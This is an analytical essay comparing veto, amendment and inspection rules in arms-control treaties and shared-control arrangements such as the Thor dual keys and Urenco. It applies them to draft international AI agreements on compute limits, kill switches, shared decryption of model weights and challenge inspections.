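India still had a second veto, however, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. India has never signed, seven others have not ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Taking a text to another forum can thus get it adopted over one state's objection, but it cannot make that state a party. Baruch's plan of 1946 had the same weakness, because it too would have started only once the necessary states had ratified it.

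The detour was still worthwhile, because most states signed the treaty and its monitoring network is running. Drafters who require consensus in a small council might therefore want a plenary that can at least adopt a text by majority. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such body, so other signatories would have to take a blocked proposal outside the treaty.

### Agendas, budgets, appointments and renewals

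A member can stop an institution from working without voting against any of its decisions. Members of the Conference on Disarmament must agree by consensus each year on a programme of work before they can negotiate, and they have mostly failed to do so since 1996. In 2009 they adopted their first programme in more than a decade, but Pakistan then blocked the arrangements for carrying it out because it opposed the planned talks on material for nuclear weapons. The Conference has not produced a treaty since the test ban. A simple majority should normally be enough to put an item on the agenda, since discussing a proposal binds nobody.

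Majority voting is riskier for budgets, because a majority of poorer members could vote to spend the richer members' money. ITER, the international fusion energy project, requires unanimity for its budget. The proposal by Scher and colleagues does too, in effect, since its two council members must agree on both the budget and each country's share of it. Their article on the institutions provides no fallback if the two disagree. Either government could therefore leave the inspectors unpaid, perhaps while still supporting inspection in public. A clause that carried forward last year's budget would remove most of that power and still let either government refuse an increase.

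Members can also block appointments. In November 1996 the United States used its Security Council veto to deny UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term, although the other fourteen members supported him. It has since disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of judges. Even without a veto, a two-thirds rule can make an appointment uncertain. Yukiya Amano became head of the IAEA in 2009 with 23 votes to 11 and one abstention. If the abstaining Board member had voted no, he would have fallen just short of two thirds.

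In the AI draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general serves four years and can serve a second term if both powers agree. A director who wants that term has a reason not to offend either power, even when deciding whether to tighten a limit in an emergency. The council can recall a director, but this also seems to need both votes, so one government could protect an official who had favoured it. A single, longer term would reduce the first problem. To avoid a vacancy, the treaty could let the incumbent stay until the council agrees on a successor, but a government that liked the incumbent would then have a reason not to agree.

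When a mandate expires unless it is renewed, any veto holder can end it by blocking renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a routine renewal for the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended their work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that expires after a fixed period unless its signatories vote to extend it. The advantage is that everyone knows when the period ends. But Finke warns that AI developers who expected no renewal could spend the time preparing to expand, and that the expiry date would give them and others an obvious time to lobby governments. If extension also required consensus, one signatory could end the limits for all. Drafters can keep the review conference but have the limits continue unless members vote to end them.

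### Changing technical limits

Members who negotiated for years over a treaty want it to be hard to amend, but its technical limits may need to change much more often than the rest of it. Most drafters therefore make some provisions easier to change than others.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful example of binding members by majority vote. Its members can make "adjustments" to how fast they cut a chemical the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two thirds of the members voting, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. It binds every member after six months, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

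The original voting rule required the support of two thirds of the members, together accounting for at least half of the consumption of the chemicals. That favoured the largest users, and in 1990 the members replaced it with the separate majorities, under which neither rich nor poor countries could impose cuts on the other group.

The procedure has made a large difference. In 1987 developed countries promised to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The members have apparently never needed to vote, though the possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to settle. It also helped that industry was developing substitutes, for which there may be no equivalent in AI.

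Adjustments cover only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new family of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. States agreed to be outvoted on the pace of controls they had already accepted, but not on whether to control new chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes amendments harder to pass than technical and administrative changes to most of its annexes. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all members at a special conference, with none voting against, and every member that voted for it must then ratify it. A technical or administrative change is approved if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the Conference decides by its usual two-thirds rule, so a single objection can't block the change.

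The drafters excluded the section on challenge inspections from the easier track, presumably because a change of procedure there could expose a military site.

Even on the easier track, an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of it, so an unopposed change takes about a year. Listing the Novichok nerve agents took longer. Attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members added two families of these agents to the treaty's list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall to about a twelfth in 27 months.

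| Change | What can stop it | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | After six months, for all members |
| Montreal amendment | Any state can decline it for itself | After enough ratifications, for states that ratify |
| Chemical treaty amendment | One vote against | After every supporter ratifies, for all members |
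| Chemical treaty technical change | An objection sends it to the Conference, where more than a third of those voting can stop it | Normally after 180 days, for all members |
| Ordinary technical change in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Either the United States or China | The draft sets no delay |
| Emergency change in the same draft | Either country, after 30 days | At once, for all members |

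### A consensus of two

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows much faster changes than either of these treaties. Its technical secretariat can propose changes to definitions and safeguards, which either power can veto. The director-general's thirty-day emergency power covers the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of forbidden research. Amendments to the treaty itself need only the agreement of the two council members and bind everyone else without ratification. Other signatories can send in suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

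Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus makes their agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". This is correct but incomplete. If an American president wanted to allow larger training runs, China could refuse, and the United States could do the same if China wanted to allow them.

But the same rule applies to tightening the limit. To hold capability steady against a threefold annual improvement, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Either government can block this by withholding its agreement, so a deadlock helps whichever side wants looser limits.

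The draft also bans research into better training methods, which should slow improvement. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some research might continue despite the ban, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another such jump, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could match what once took about 7 × 10²⁴. That is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two of the 2025 models that the draft's limit would have ruled out.

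The director-general could tighten the limit on the same day as such a jump, but either government could restore the old limit a month later. A government might do so out of suspicion rather than recklessness, because a limit on computation hurts a country with plentiful chips more than one with clever algorithms. Each government might think a proposal to tighten the limit was designed to weaken its country.

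The draft gives each power a general veto over the secretariat's decisions but does not specify whether that veto applies during the first thirty days. If it does, an emergency change may last only hours. The draft also does not specify whether the director-general can reissue a change when it lapses. If so, a director-general with one government's support could renew a temporary limit indefinitely, since the other government could not recall the director-general on its own.

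The treaty sketch of September 2025 has the same thirty-day power but gives the final decision to a majority of its fifteen-member council. If members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, they vote. No single state can then restore the old limit, although the United States or China might ignore a new limit it voted against.

A two-member council can't have a majority short of unanimity, so to favor caution its drafters would have to change what happens when the two governments disagree. An emergency reduction could stay in force unless both governments voted to end it, while any increase would still need both votes. Or the treaty could lower the limit automatically by a set fraction each year unless both governments agreed to stop.

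The objection to such a ratchet is that it turns mistakes into permanent rules. Scher and colleagues themselves worry about "overzealous actors" who might impose misguided restrictions that do little good. A limit that fell by two thirds each year would reach 10²² after about four years. The draft leaves training below that level unsupervised, so all licensed training would disappear unless both governments intervened. If only one government thought the danger had passed, it would have to withdraw or wait for the other to agree.

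Finke asks how signatories should decide when to relax the limits. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the Montreal Protocol and the NPT, sets conditions under which it would end altogether. A panel of experts could judge when AI development had become safe, but governments might disagree with it and resent the loss of control. Companies would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition. He recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development that will apply afterwards.

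He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. It would have to give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. Easier withdrawal makes governments more willing to accept a rule that can tighten without their consent, but it also makes the rule less binding.

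## Joint custody and dual keys

A veto written into a treaty works only while governments obey the treaty. A state that loses a vote can go ahead anyway if it has the equipment. Drafters can back up a veto physically with dual-key control, which requires two or more key holders to act together to use the equipment.

### The Thor missiles in Britain

From 1958 to 1963 Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton nuclear warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two governments shared control of them. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers kept custody of the warheads. Orders reached each squadron through separate British and American chains of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

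Either key holder could stop a launch, but neither could launch alone. In general, if equipment needs any *k* of *n* key holders to turn their keys, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop its use. For Thor, *n* and *k* were both two, so a single refusal was enough.

Under pressure from the Labour opposition over American weapons, the British government had asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The control it got was real. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, so Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden the British key.

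The American key was the weaker of the two. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault, but the Thors never had electronic locks, and British crews could perhaps have armed them on their own in a crisis. One launch officer recalled that working out ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions.

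The Americans could have had firmer custody by storing the warheads away from the missiles, as the governments first planned. But preparing a missile would then have taken 24 hours with the warheads at the main missile bases, or 57 hours with them at Lakenheath, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and the decision to fit the warheads permanently came in May 1960. The US Secretary of State had been warned that America could hardly claim exclusive custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys", and Britain, which held the other key, could make the same claim.

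The two keys controlled only the launch of the missiles, not their readiness. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The British key gave Britain no say over the thousands of other American warheads. President Kennedy had promised to tell the Prime Minister before taking drastic action, but the Foreign Office's top official noted that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". Britain could therefore veto a Thor launch but not a war in which the Thor bases would have been obvious targets.

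### The NATO fleet that nobody could agree how to fire

The United States also proposed a Multilateral Force, which would have shared control among many more governments. According to Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers*, it would have had twenty surface ships with Polaris nuclear missiles and mixed allied crews. The Wilson Center traces the idea to European doubts about the American security guarantee, which grew once Soviet missiles could reach the United States.

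Mixed crews would have made it hard for one country to seize a ship, but they did not settle who could order it to fire. Kustnetsov, in *The Multilateral Force debates*, reports that Kennedy's 1963 guidelines included a committee whose vote to fire would have to be unanimous. Time reported that the United States would keep its veto at first and that some members' executive body would eventually take control. The West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, wanted the Americans to give up any special veto as soon as the fleet existed. West Germany was to pay 40% of the costs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*. The British defence minister told Parliament in June 1964 that the working group had decided nothing, but that he assumed an American veto would apply (Hansard, 1964).

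The members could not agree on whether the United States should have a veto because each option was unacceptable to someone. A veto would make the fleet depend on the same American decision that Europeans already doubted. But if the allies could fire without American consent, they could start a nuclear war that destroyed American cities. Some British members of parliament were also uneasy about West German officers controlling missiles.

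Requiring unanimity gave every government a veto but made the threat to fire less believable. Suppose each of the eight governments in the working group would independently agree to fire with probability 0.9 (an invented figure). All eight would then agree only 43% of the time. That would help prevent a reckless launch, but the fleet was meant to convince Moscow that it would fire if attacked.

Few allies wanted a key enough to solve the problem. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found that Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece were "relatively satisfied" without a share in nuclear control, and that only West Germany was restless. France strongly opposed the proposed fleet. The allies never built it. In 1966 they instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where members could discuss nuclear policy without holding a key.

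### Urenco and the Brazilian contract

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands managed to share a dangerous civil technology. Their company Urenco enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer, bomb material. The three governments agreed its rules in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, printed in *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971).

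A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company and decides unanimously. It must approve exports of equipment or enriched uranium, the sharing of technical information, the granting of licences abroad and the choice of sites for major plants. It can also give the company binding orders. The governments also promised not to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership, and not to let the company make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

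On paper, any of the three governments could stop an export by refusing to agree. The Dutch had reason to try in the late 1970s, when Urenco had a contract to fuel two Brazilian reactors from 1981. Brazil was outside the NPT, and the Dutch wanted stricter control over the plutonium it might later extract from the used fuel. But the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) judged Dutch leverage "slight", because Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil whatever the Dutch decided.

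If they had done so alone, they would have broken their promise not to sell outside the partnership. They also could not have lawfully left it in time, because the treaty allowed withdrawal only after ten years in force and with a year's notice, so July 1982 was the earliest possible date. But Britain had its own enrichment plant at Capenhurst, and according to the CIA, some West German businessmen wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau. The partners could also have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had refused to enlarge the plant at Almelo.

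The Dutch government accepted weaker safeguards in December 1977, and its parliament then demanded stronger ones. In March 1978 a British member of parliament asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, to use Britain's own veto. He replied, "There is no need for a veto" (Hansard (1978)). The talks continued until September, when the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes on safeguards for uranium that Urenco enriched in the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978) contains the related letters to Bonn. The Dutch thus obtained separate terms for the output of the plant in the Netherlands, where their refusal was hardest to bypass.

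Voting rights could not protect Urenco's centrifuge designs once someone had copied them. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge know-how home to Pakistan, which used it to enrich uranium for weapons. Urenco's American plant later received its centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", which its staff can run but are not supposed to open. Drafters can therefore let a member use a machine without giving it the knowledge to build one.

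### Kill switches and shared keys for AI

Copying is a greater danger with AI, because the valuable part of a trained system is its weights, a file of numbers that a thief can copy without removing the original. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project proposes two physical checks in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. The weights would be encrypted, and two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt them.

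The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies instead on the American and Chinese inspectors who must both approve each monitored training run.

| | Forethought's kill switches | Forethought's shared decryption | On-site approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start? | Nobody; a switch only stops | Any six founders | The operator, after both inspectors sign |
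| Who can stop? | Apparently any one founder | Any four, but only before decryption | Either inspector beforehand; afterwards the secretariat, unless either power vetoes its order |
| Who can seize or copy? | The host country can seize the chips | The host can copy decrypted weights | The host can seize the chips; the secretariat can request the model |
| What if a holder is absent? | The system keeps running | Three can be absent | No run may start |
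| What if a holder is coerced? | One is enough to stop the project | A thief needs six | One can block a run; approving one takes both |

The six-of-nine lock uses well-understood mathematics. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two people recover a secret number together, its owner draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about where the line crosses the axis, but two points determine it. To require six holders, the owner uses a curve of degree five, which can be determined from any six points but not from five. The founders would share the decryption key this way rather than divide the weights, because six holders with a ninth of the file each could not reconstruct all of it.

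Suppose each founder has an independent 10% chance of losing its share to a thief. The chance that the thief gets six shares is then about 1 in 16,000. If each founder instead has a 10% chance of losing control of its kill switch, the chance that at least one does is 61%. The 10% is invented, and a flaw in software that all nine use would invalidate the calculation. But an attacker can stop the project by compromising only the weakest founder, while stealing the weights requires compromising six.

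A founder could also misuse its own switch. New Zealand, with a tiny stake, could halt a trillion-dollar project to get better terms. Forethought does not specify who could restart the system. If the founder that stopped it had to agree, its switch would be a permanent veto. If six founders could restart it, the switch would pause the system long enough for a meeting, which seems better. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* instead proposes collective off-switches and keeps unilateral intervention for extreme cases.

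The decryption rule is also less favourable to Washington than the voting rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine key shares, so six other founders could decrypt the weights without it and perhaps run the system in their half of the data centres. Washington might insist that its own share always be required. The others would still be protected against an American takeover, because the United States would still need five of them to decrypt the weights, but it could lock them out by withholding its share.

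Neither check appears in Forethought's draft treaty text, which requires half the computing power to be on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Because the United States is a founding member, that wording, read literally, would allow all the computing power to be on American territory.

### Two signatures before a training run

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the operator must give the inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. The inspectors check that the code uses only approved techniques, and either inspector can demand changes. This applies to runs in every member country, so the two powers could delay a French or Indian project, but French and Indian inspectors would have no say over the two powers' projects.

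Once a run has started, a veto can keep it going rather than block it. The secretariat can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying abilities, but each council member can veto the secretariat's decisions. The draft does not let an inspector withdraw an approval. China could refuse to let an American run begin, but if it approved the run and then changed its mind, the United States could veto a pause ordered by the secretariat.

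Even a short delay could be enough for a large run to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach it. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours. Drafters could prevent this by requiring both inspectors to sign again for each tenth of the computation, with the run stopping unless both do.

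The copying rules are also loose. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but the secretariat can request copies of the model during and after training. Another article requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Together, these provisions seem to entitle both countries to a copy of any monitored model, wherever it is trained. That may be unintended, and a clause keeping the models at the training site would prevent it.

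A signature requirement also does not physically stop a host government, which would still have the chips, the code and the electricity after sending the inspectors home. The inspectors would then serve mainly to provide warning, as the Atomic Development Authority's plants would have done under the 1946 plan. Warning is less useful when a computing run takes a day than when a bomb takes a year to build.

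### Locks that the host cannot pick

An AI lock has to be part of the machinery to work as the American key did on Thor. Scher and colleagues allow for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely. But the council acts by consensus, so neither power could use this against the other. They warn that today's chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. They want inspectors permanently on site or the chips powered off until better chips exist.

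They rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. The estimate assumes a state that cheats in secret and fears being caught. Forethought's kill switches would have to work against a government that has openly seized the building, which is harder.

If a switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can block the signal by cutting the cable. A chip could instead shut down unless it keeps receiving signed permission from the founders. The host would then have to defeat the chip's protections to keep it running, but a network failure or an absent founder could stop the whole project. Even a perfect switch covers only the project's own chips, and a government with a copy of the weights could run the model on others.

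The shared key has a similar weakness. It protects weights in storage, but ordinary chips need them decrypted to run the model, and the weights exist in usable form during training, before they are encrypted. Some processors keep their memory encrypted while running, though researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken such protections. Forethought itself proposes shared decryption only "if technically feasible".

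Outsiders are a threat too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A joint project would have that help from nine governments, but Forethought concedes that involving more actors could make security harder.

Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that an AI "off-switch" means the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI development, and that this capability still has to be built, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. For now, the most dependable part of Forethought's design is probably its simplest, which is to put half the data centres outside the United States. An American government could not seize those by acting within its own borders, although each of the other host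 countries could seize the ones on its territory.

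## Authorising an inspection

Shared keys and resident inspectors cover only the sites a state has declared. If members suspect that it is hiding another, somebody must be able to send inspectors there, probably against the state's wishes. A treaty can let the inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it, or only if the council votes to approve it. The choice matters most when many governments would rather not take sides, because abstentions make it harder to stop an inspection under the first rule and harder to start one under the second.

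### Thirty-one votes to stop a chemical inspection

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the council may stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The inspection goes ahead if eleven members vote against stopping it, abstain or miss the meeting.

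Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Blocking the inspection still takes 31 votes, so if both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote and nine of them are enough to let it go ahead.

A US government commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describes this rule as a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The negotiators gave the council a vote, but one that would be hard to organise and win in half a day.

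The commentary adds that an accuser need not reveal sensitive intelligence in its request. It can also withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors are due at the border, so the council's time may run out before it learns where the inspection would take place. An accused state that sits on the council has the advantage of hearing about the request at once, while states without a seat may not hear for days.

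After an inspection, the council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accuser misused its right to request one. If so, the council can consider charging the accuser for some of the cost.

### What the inspected state can keep covered

The inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though it can limit what the inspectors see. Under the rules for "managed access" in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the substances listed in the treaty. It can ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has covered is unrelated to the accusation.

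The state can also delay the inspection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. If the site is undeclared, the state can dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected and need not let the team inside until 108 hours after its arrival, which is five days after the minimum notice. The state has up to 12 hours after the team's arrival to start logging vehicles that leave the site, so vehicles may leave unrecorded for a day or more after the notice. Inspectors may search departing lorries, subject to managed access, but not people or their private cars. Once the inspectors are on site, they have 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

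Five days may not be enough to clean a nerve-agent plant, because traces can remain in drains and soil. A data centre's operator could delete a model and its training logs in minutes, or an employee could carry the model out on a small drive. The right to cover and log off computers would also suit AI poorly, because the computers are what inspectors come to examine. Drafters who copy the chemical treaty's voting rule would therefore need different access rules.

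### Thirty votes to start a nuclear test inspection

An inspection under the test ban treaty, which is not in force, would instead need votes in favour from at least 30 of the council's 51 members within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members could block it by voting no or abstaining.

A US government analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* recounts the dispute behind the 30-vote threshold. Some negotiators wanted a "red light" system, in which inspections would go ahead unless the council stopped them, as under the chemical treaty. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the council would have to approve inspections, and some of these negotiators wanted to require a two-thirds majority. Two thirds of 51 is 34 and a simple majority is 26, so 30 is halfway between them.

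Supporters of quick inspections worried that some signs of a nuclear explosion would fade while the council talked. Their opponents wanted the accused state to have a chance to explain first, since an odd signal might come from an earthquake or a mine blast. Some states also objected to requests based on satellites and other national intelligence, because the countries with the best equipment could use such evidence selectively. The final text allows this evidence and gives the accused state up to 72 hours to explain itself, within the 96 hours the council has to decide.

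There is a reasonable case for setting a higher bar for test ban inspections than for chemical weapons inspections. A test ban inspection can last 60 days and be extended by up to 70 more, compared with 84 hours for a chemical inspection. The test ban treaty's monitoring stations should also give council members some shared evidence before they vote, whereas a suspicion about a chemical plant may rest entirely on one government's word.

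The threshold is still high. If every member from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe supported a request, it would have 17 votes and still need 13 of the other 34. An accused state with many trading partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America might be able to block the request by persuading enough of them to stay out of the quarrel, without convincing any of them that it was innocent.

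Once an inspection has begun, the default changes. The inspectors report within 25 days and carry on unless the council votes to stop them:

| Decision | If the council does not act | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | No inspection | 30 to start |
| Continue after the 25-day report | Inspection continues | 26 to stop |
| Drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 to allow |
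| Extend beyond 60 days | Inspection ends | 26 to extend |
| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | Inspection ends | 34 to continue |

An accused state can therefore prevent an inspection if 22 members are sympathetic or timid, but it needs 26 members to vote to end one that has started. This seems sensible, since inspectors who have spent 25 days at a site know more about it than the council did when it sent them.

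### North Korea and the IAEA's special inspections

The IAEA's staff can request a special inspection when a state's declarations do not explain what the staff have found. No other member has to accuse the state. The state can contest the request, but if the Board decides by an ordinary majority that access is essential and urgent, the state must provide it without delay.

North Korea tested this power in 1993. It had told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

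In February the IAEA's director-general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. The Board saw the photographs and backed him, giving North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but did not let inspectors into either site.

Scher and colleagues cite the case as a precedent for inspections based on national intelligence. It is a good precedent for authorising such an inspection, because the agency found the discrepancy, a member supplied the photographs and the Board acted within weeks. The rules worked as intended, but North Korea still refused to let the inspectors in. The other members learned something from that refusal, and the Board soon found North Korea in breach of its obligations.

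How much a refusal to admit inspectors reveals depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that members think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would always refuse. If half of innocent states would also refuse, to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the probability of cheating only to 18%. If only 5% would, a refusal raises it to 69%. Managed access is useful partly because an innocent state that can cover its secrets has less reason to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

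In the three decades after 1993, the IAEA did not demand another special inspection, even when Syria restricted access after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. The agency came to rely more on an Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. The protocol allows inspectors to visit a wider range of places at short notice without starting a public confrontation, but only in states that have accepted it.

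### The inspection clauses in the AI drafts

The treaty sketch of September 2025 appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article X of the sketch, a challenge inspection needs "approval by a majority of the Executive Council", which has fifteen members. The permanent members have no veto, so eight members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that government's objection.

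The November draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus between the United States and China to authorise an inspection, so either can veto an inspection of its own territory or a friendly country's. The rule changed because the smaller council has only two members, and a majority of two requires both.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their mechanism on the chemical treaty, and they quote its clause giving every member the right to request an inspection anywhere. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, and the accused state cannot vote. Their draft leaves out these rules, which make the right effective. It requires the council to approve the inspection, and the accused state may hold one of the two votes. If the draft barred both accuser and accused from voting, nobody could decide on an American request to inspect a Chinese site, so the inspection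 would have to be either automatic or impossible.

The two AI drafts share most of their other limits. Each differs from the chemical treaty in some way that could matter as much as the vote:

| | Chemical treaty | Both AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Council's deadline | 12 hours | None stated |
| Access to an undeclared site | Up to 108 hours after the team arrives, with at least 12 hours' notice before that | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
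| Who picks the inspectors? | The director-general; nobody from the accusing or accused state | Accuser and accused must both approve them |
| Searches of people leaving | No | Yes, during the 24 hours |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member's territory |

The 24-hour deadline is an improvement, but it runs only from when the council calls for the inspection, and the drafts set no limit on how long the council may take to decide. In the November draft, a member that raises a concern must also notify the suspect, which has five days to explain. Even if the accuser requests an inspection immediately, a suspect on the council will know about it throughout the debate. Searching people at the gate will not stop anyone from deleting a model or sending it out over the network.

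Joint approval of inspectors could work as a second veto. Under both drafts, the secretariat would keep lists of approved inspectors, but neither has a rule for a state that approves nobody or keeps striking out names. The chemical treaty also lets states object to inspectors on its list, but not after the state to be inspected has received notice of an inspection. The AI drafts could include the same rule and cap the number of names a state may reject.

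Twenty inspections a year might be plenty for finding a hidden complex with thousands of chips, which would be hard to disguise, but would be far too few for finding small clusters. The November draft requires monitoring for as few as three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building, so a country could have thousands of suspicious rooms. If intelligence narrowed these to 100 rooms, and one of them contained a hidden cluster, inspecting 20 at random would have a 20% chance of finding it.

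A yearly limit could also replace the vote. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. No council had to approve them, because the treaty gave each side its own quota of visits. Washington and Beijing could give each other a fixed number of inspections too. Each would then know the most inspections a malicious rival could impose on it. Their quotas would have to be separate, or a suspect's friends could use up the year's visits on harmless buildings.

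The comparison makes the idea look a little better than it is, because most START inspections took place at declared bases. Letting a rival pick an undeclared military building is much harder to accept. The drafts require inspectors to take "absolute care" of sensitive information but have no equivalent of managed access. The United States and China would probably want such a provision before they gave up their vetoes.

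### National intelligence as a partial answer

Scher and colleagues propose other sources of information besides challenge inspections. The separate American and Chinese verification efforts would each use their own country's intelligence agencies as well as the secretariat's data. All members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Whistleblowers could report to the secretariat or a foreign government, and members would offer them asylum. Declared chip clusters would be open to inspection anyway, so a veto would mainly protect undeclared sites.

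China could not keep Washington uninformed just by vetoing an inspection, because a satellite can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and an insider can explain what the building is for. In some cases that might be enough for a government to make up its mind.

However, it would often not answer the hardest question, which is whether a building that uses a lot of power is training a forbidden AI system or running an existing one, as the draft allows. The two can look the same from above. Scher and colleagues concede that spying on a rival may not be feasible inside military facilities. A veto is also most likely there. The other signatories, most of which have no comparable intelligence services, would have to choose between an American account and a Chinese one.

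The September sketch also lets members use their own intelligence, but it has no matching clause for independent American and Chinese efforts. Its majority vote makes such a clause less necessary.

### One request under four rules

Suppose a state asks to inspect a suspected site in another country. Two fifths of the council favour the inspection, one fifth oppose it, and the other two fifths prefer not to take sides. Neither state is on the council, except in the example for the November AI draft, where the United States asks to inspect a site in China.

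| Rule | For | Against | Staying out | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty | 16 | 8 | 17 | 31 to stop | Goes ahead |
| Test ban treaty | 20 | 10 | 21 | 30 to start | Blocked |
| September AI sketch | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 to start | Blocked |
| November AI draft | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 to start | Blocked |

Only the chemical treaty allows the inspection, and it would still do so if all 17 undecided members joined the opponents, giving them 25 votes. Under the test ban treaty, the inspection fails because so many members abstain, even though twice as many support it as oppose it.

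The result under the September sketch depends on what "a majority" means, because *Article III* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires one for approval without adding "of the Executive Council". If it means a majority of the votes cast, six votes to three would be enough. A drafter should define the term before any party has a site it wants to hide from inspectors.

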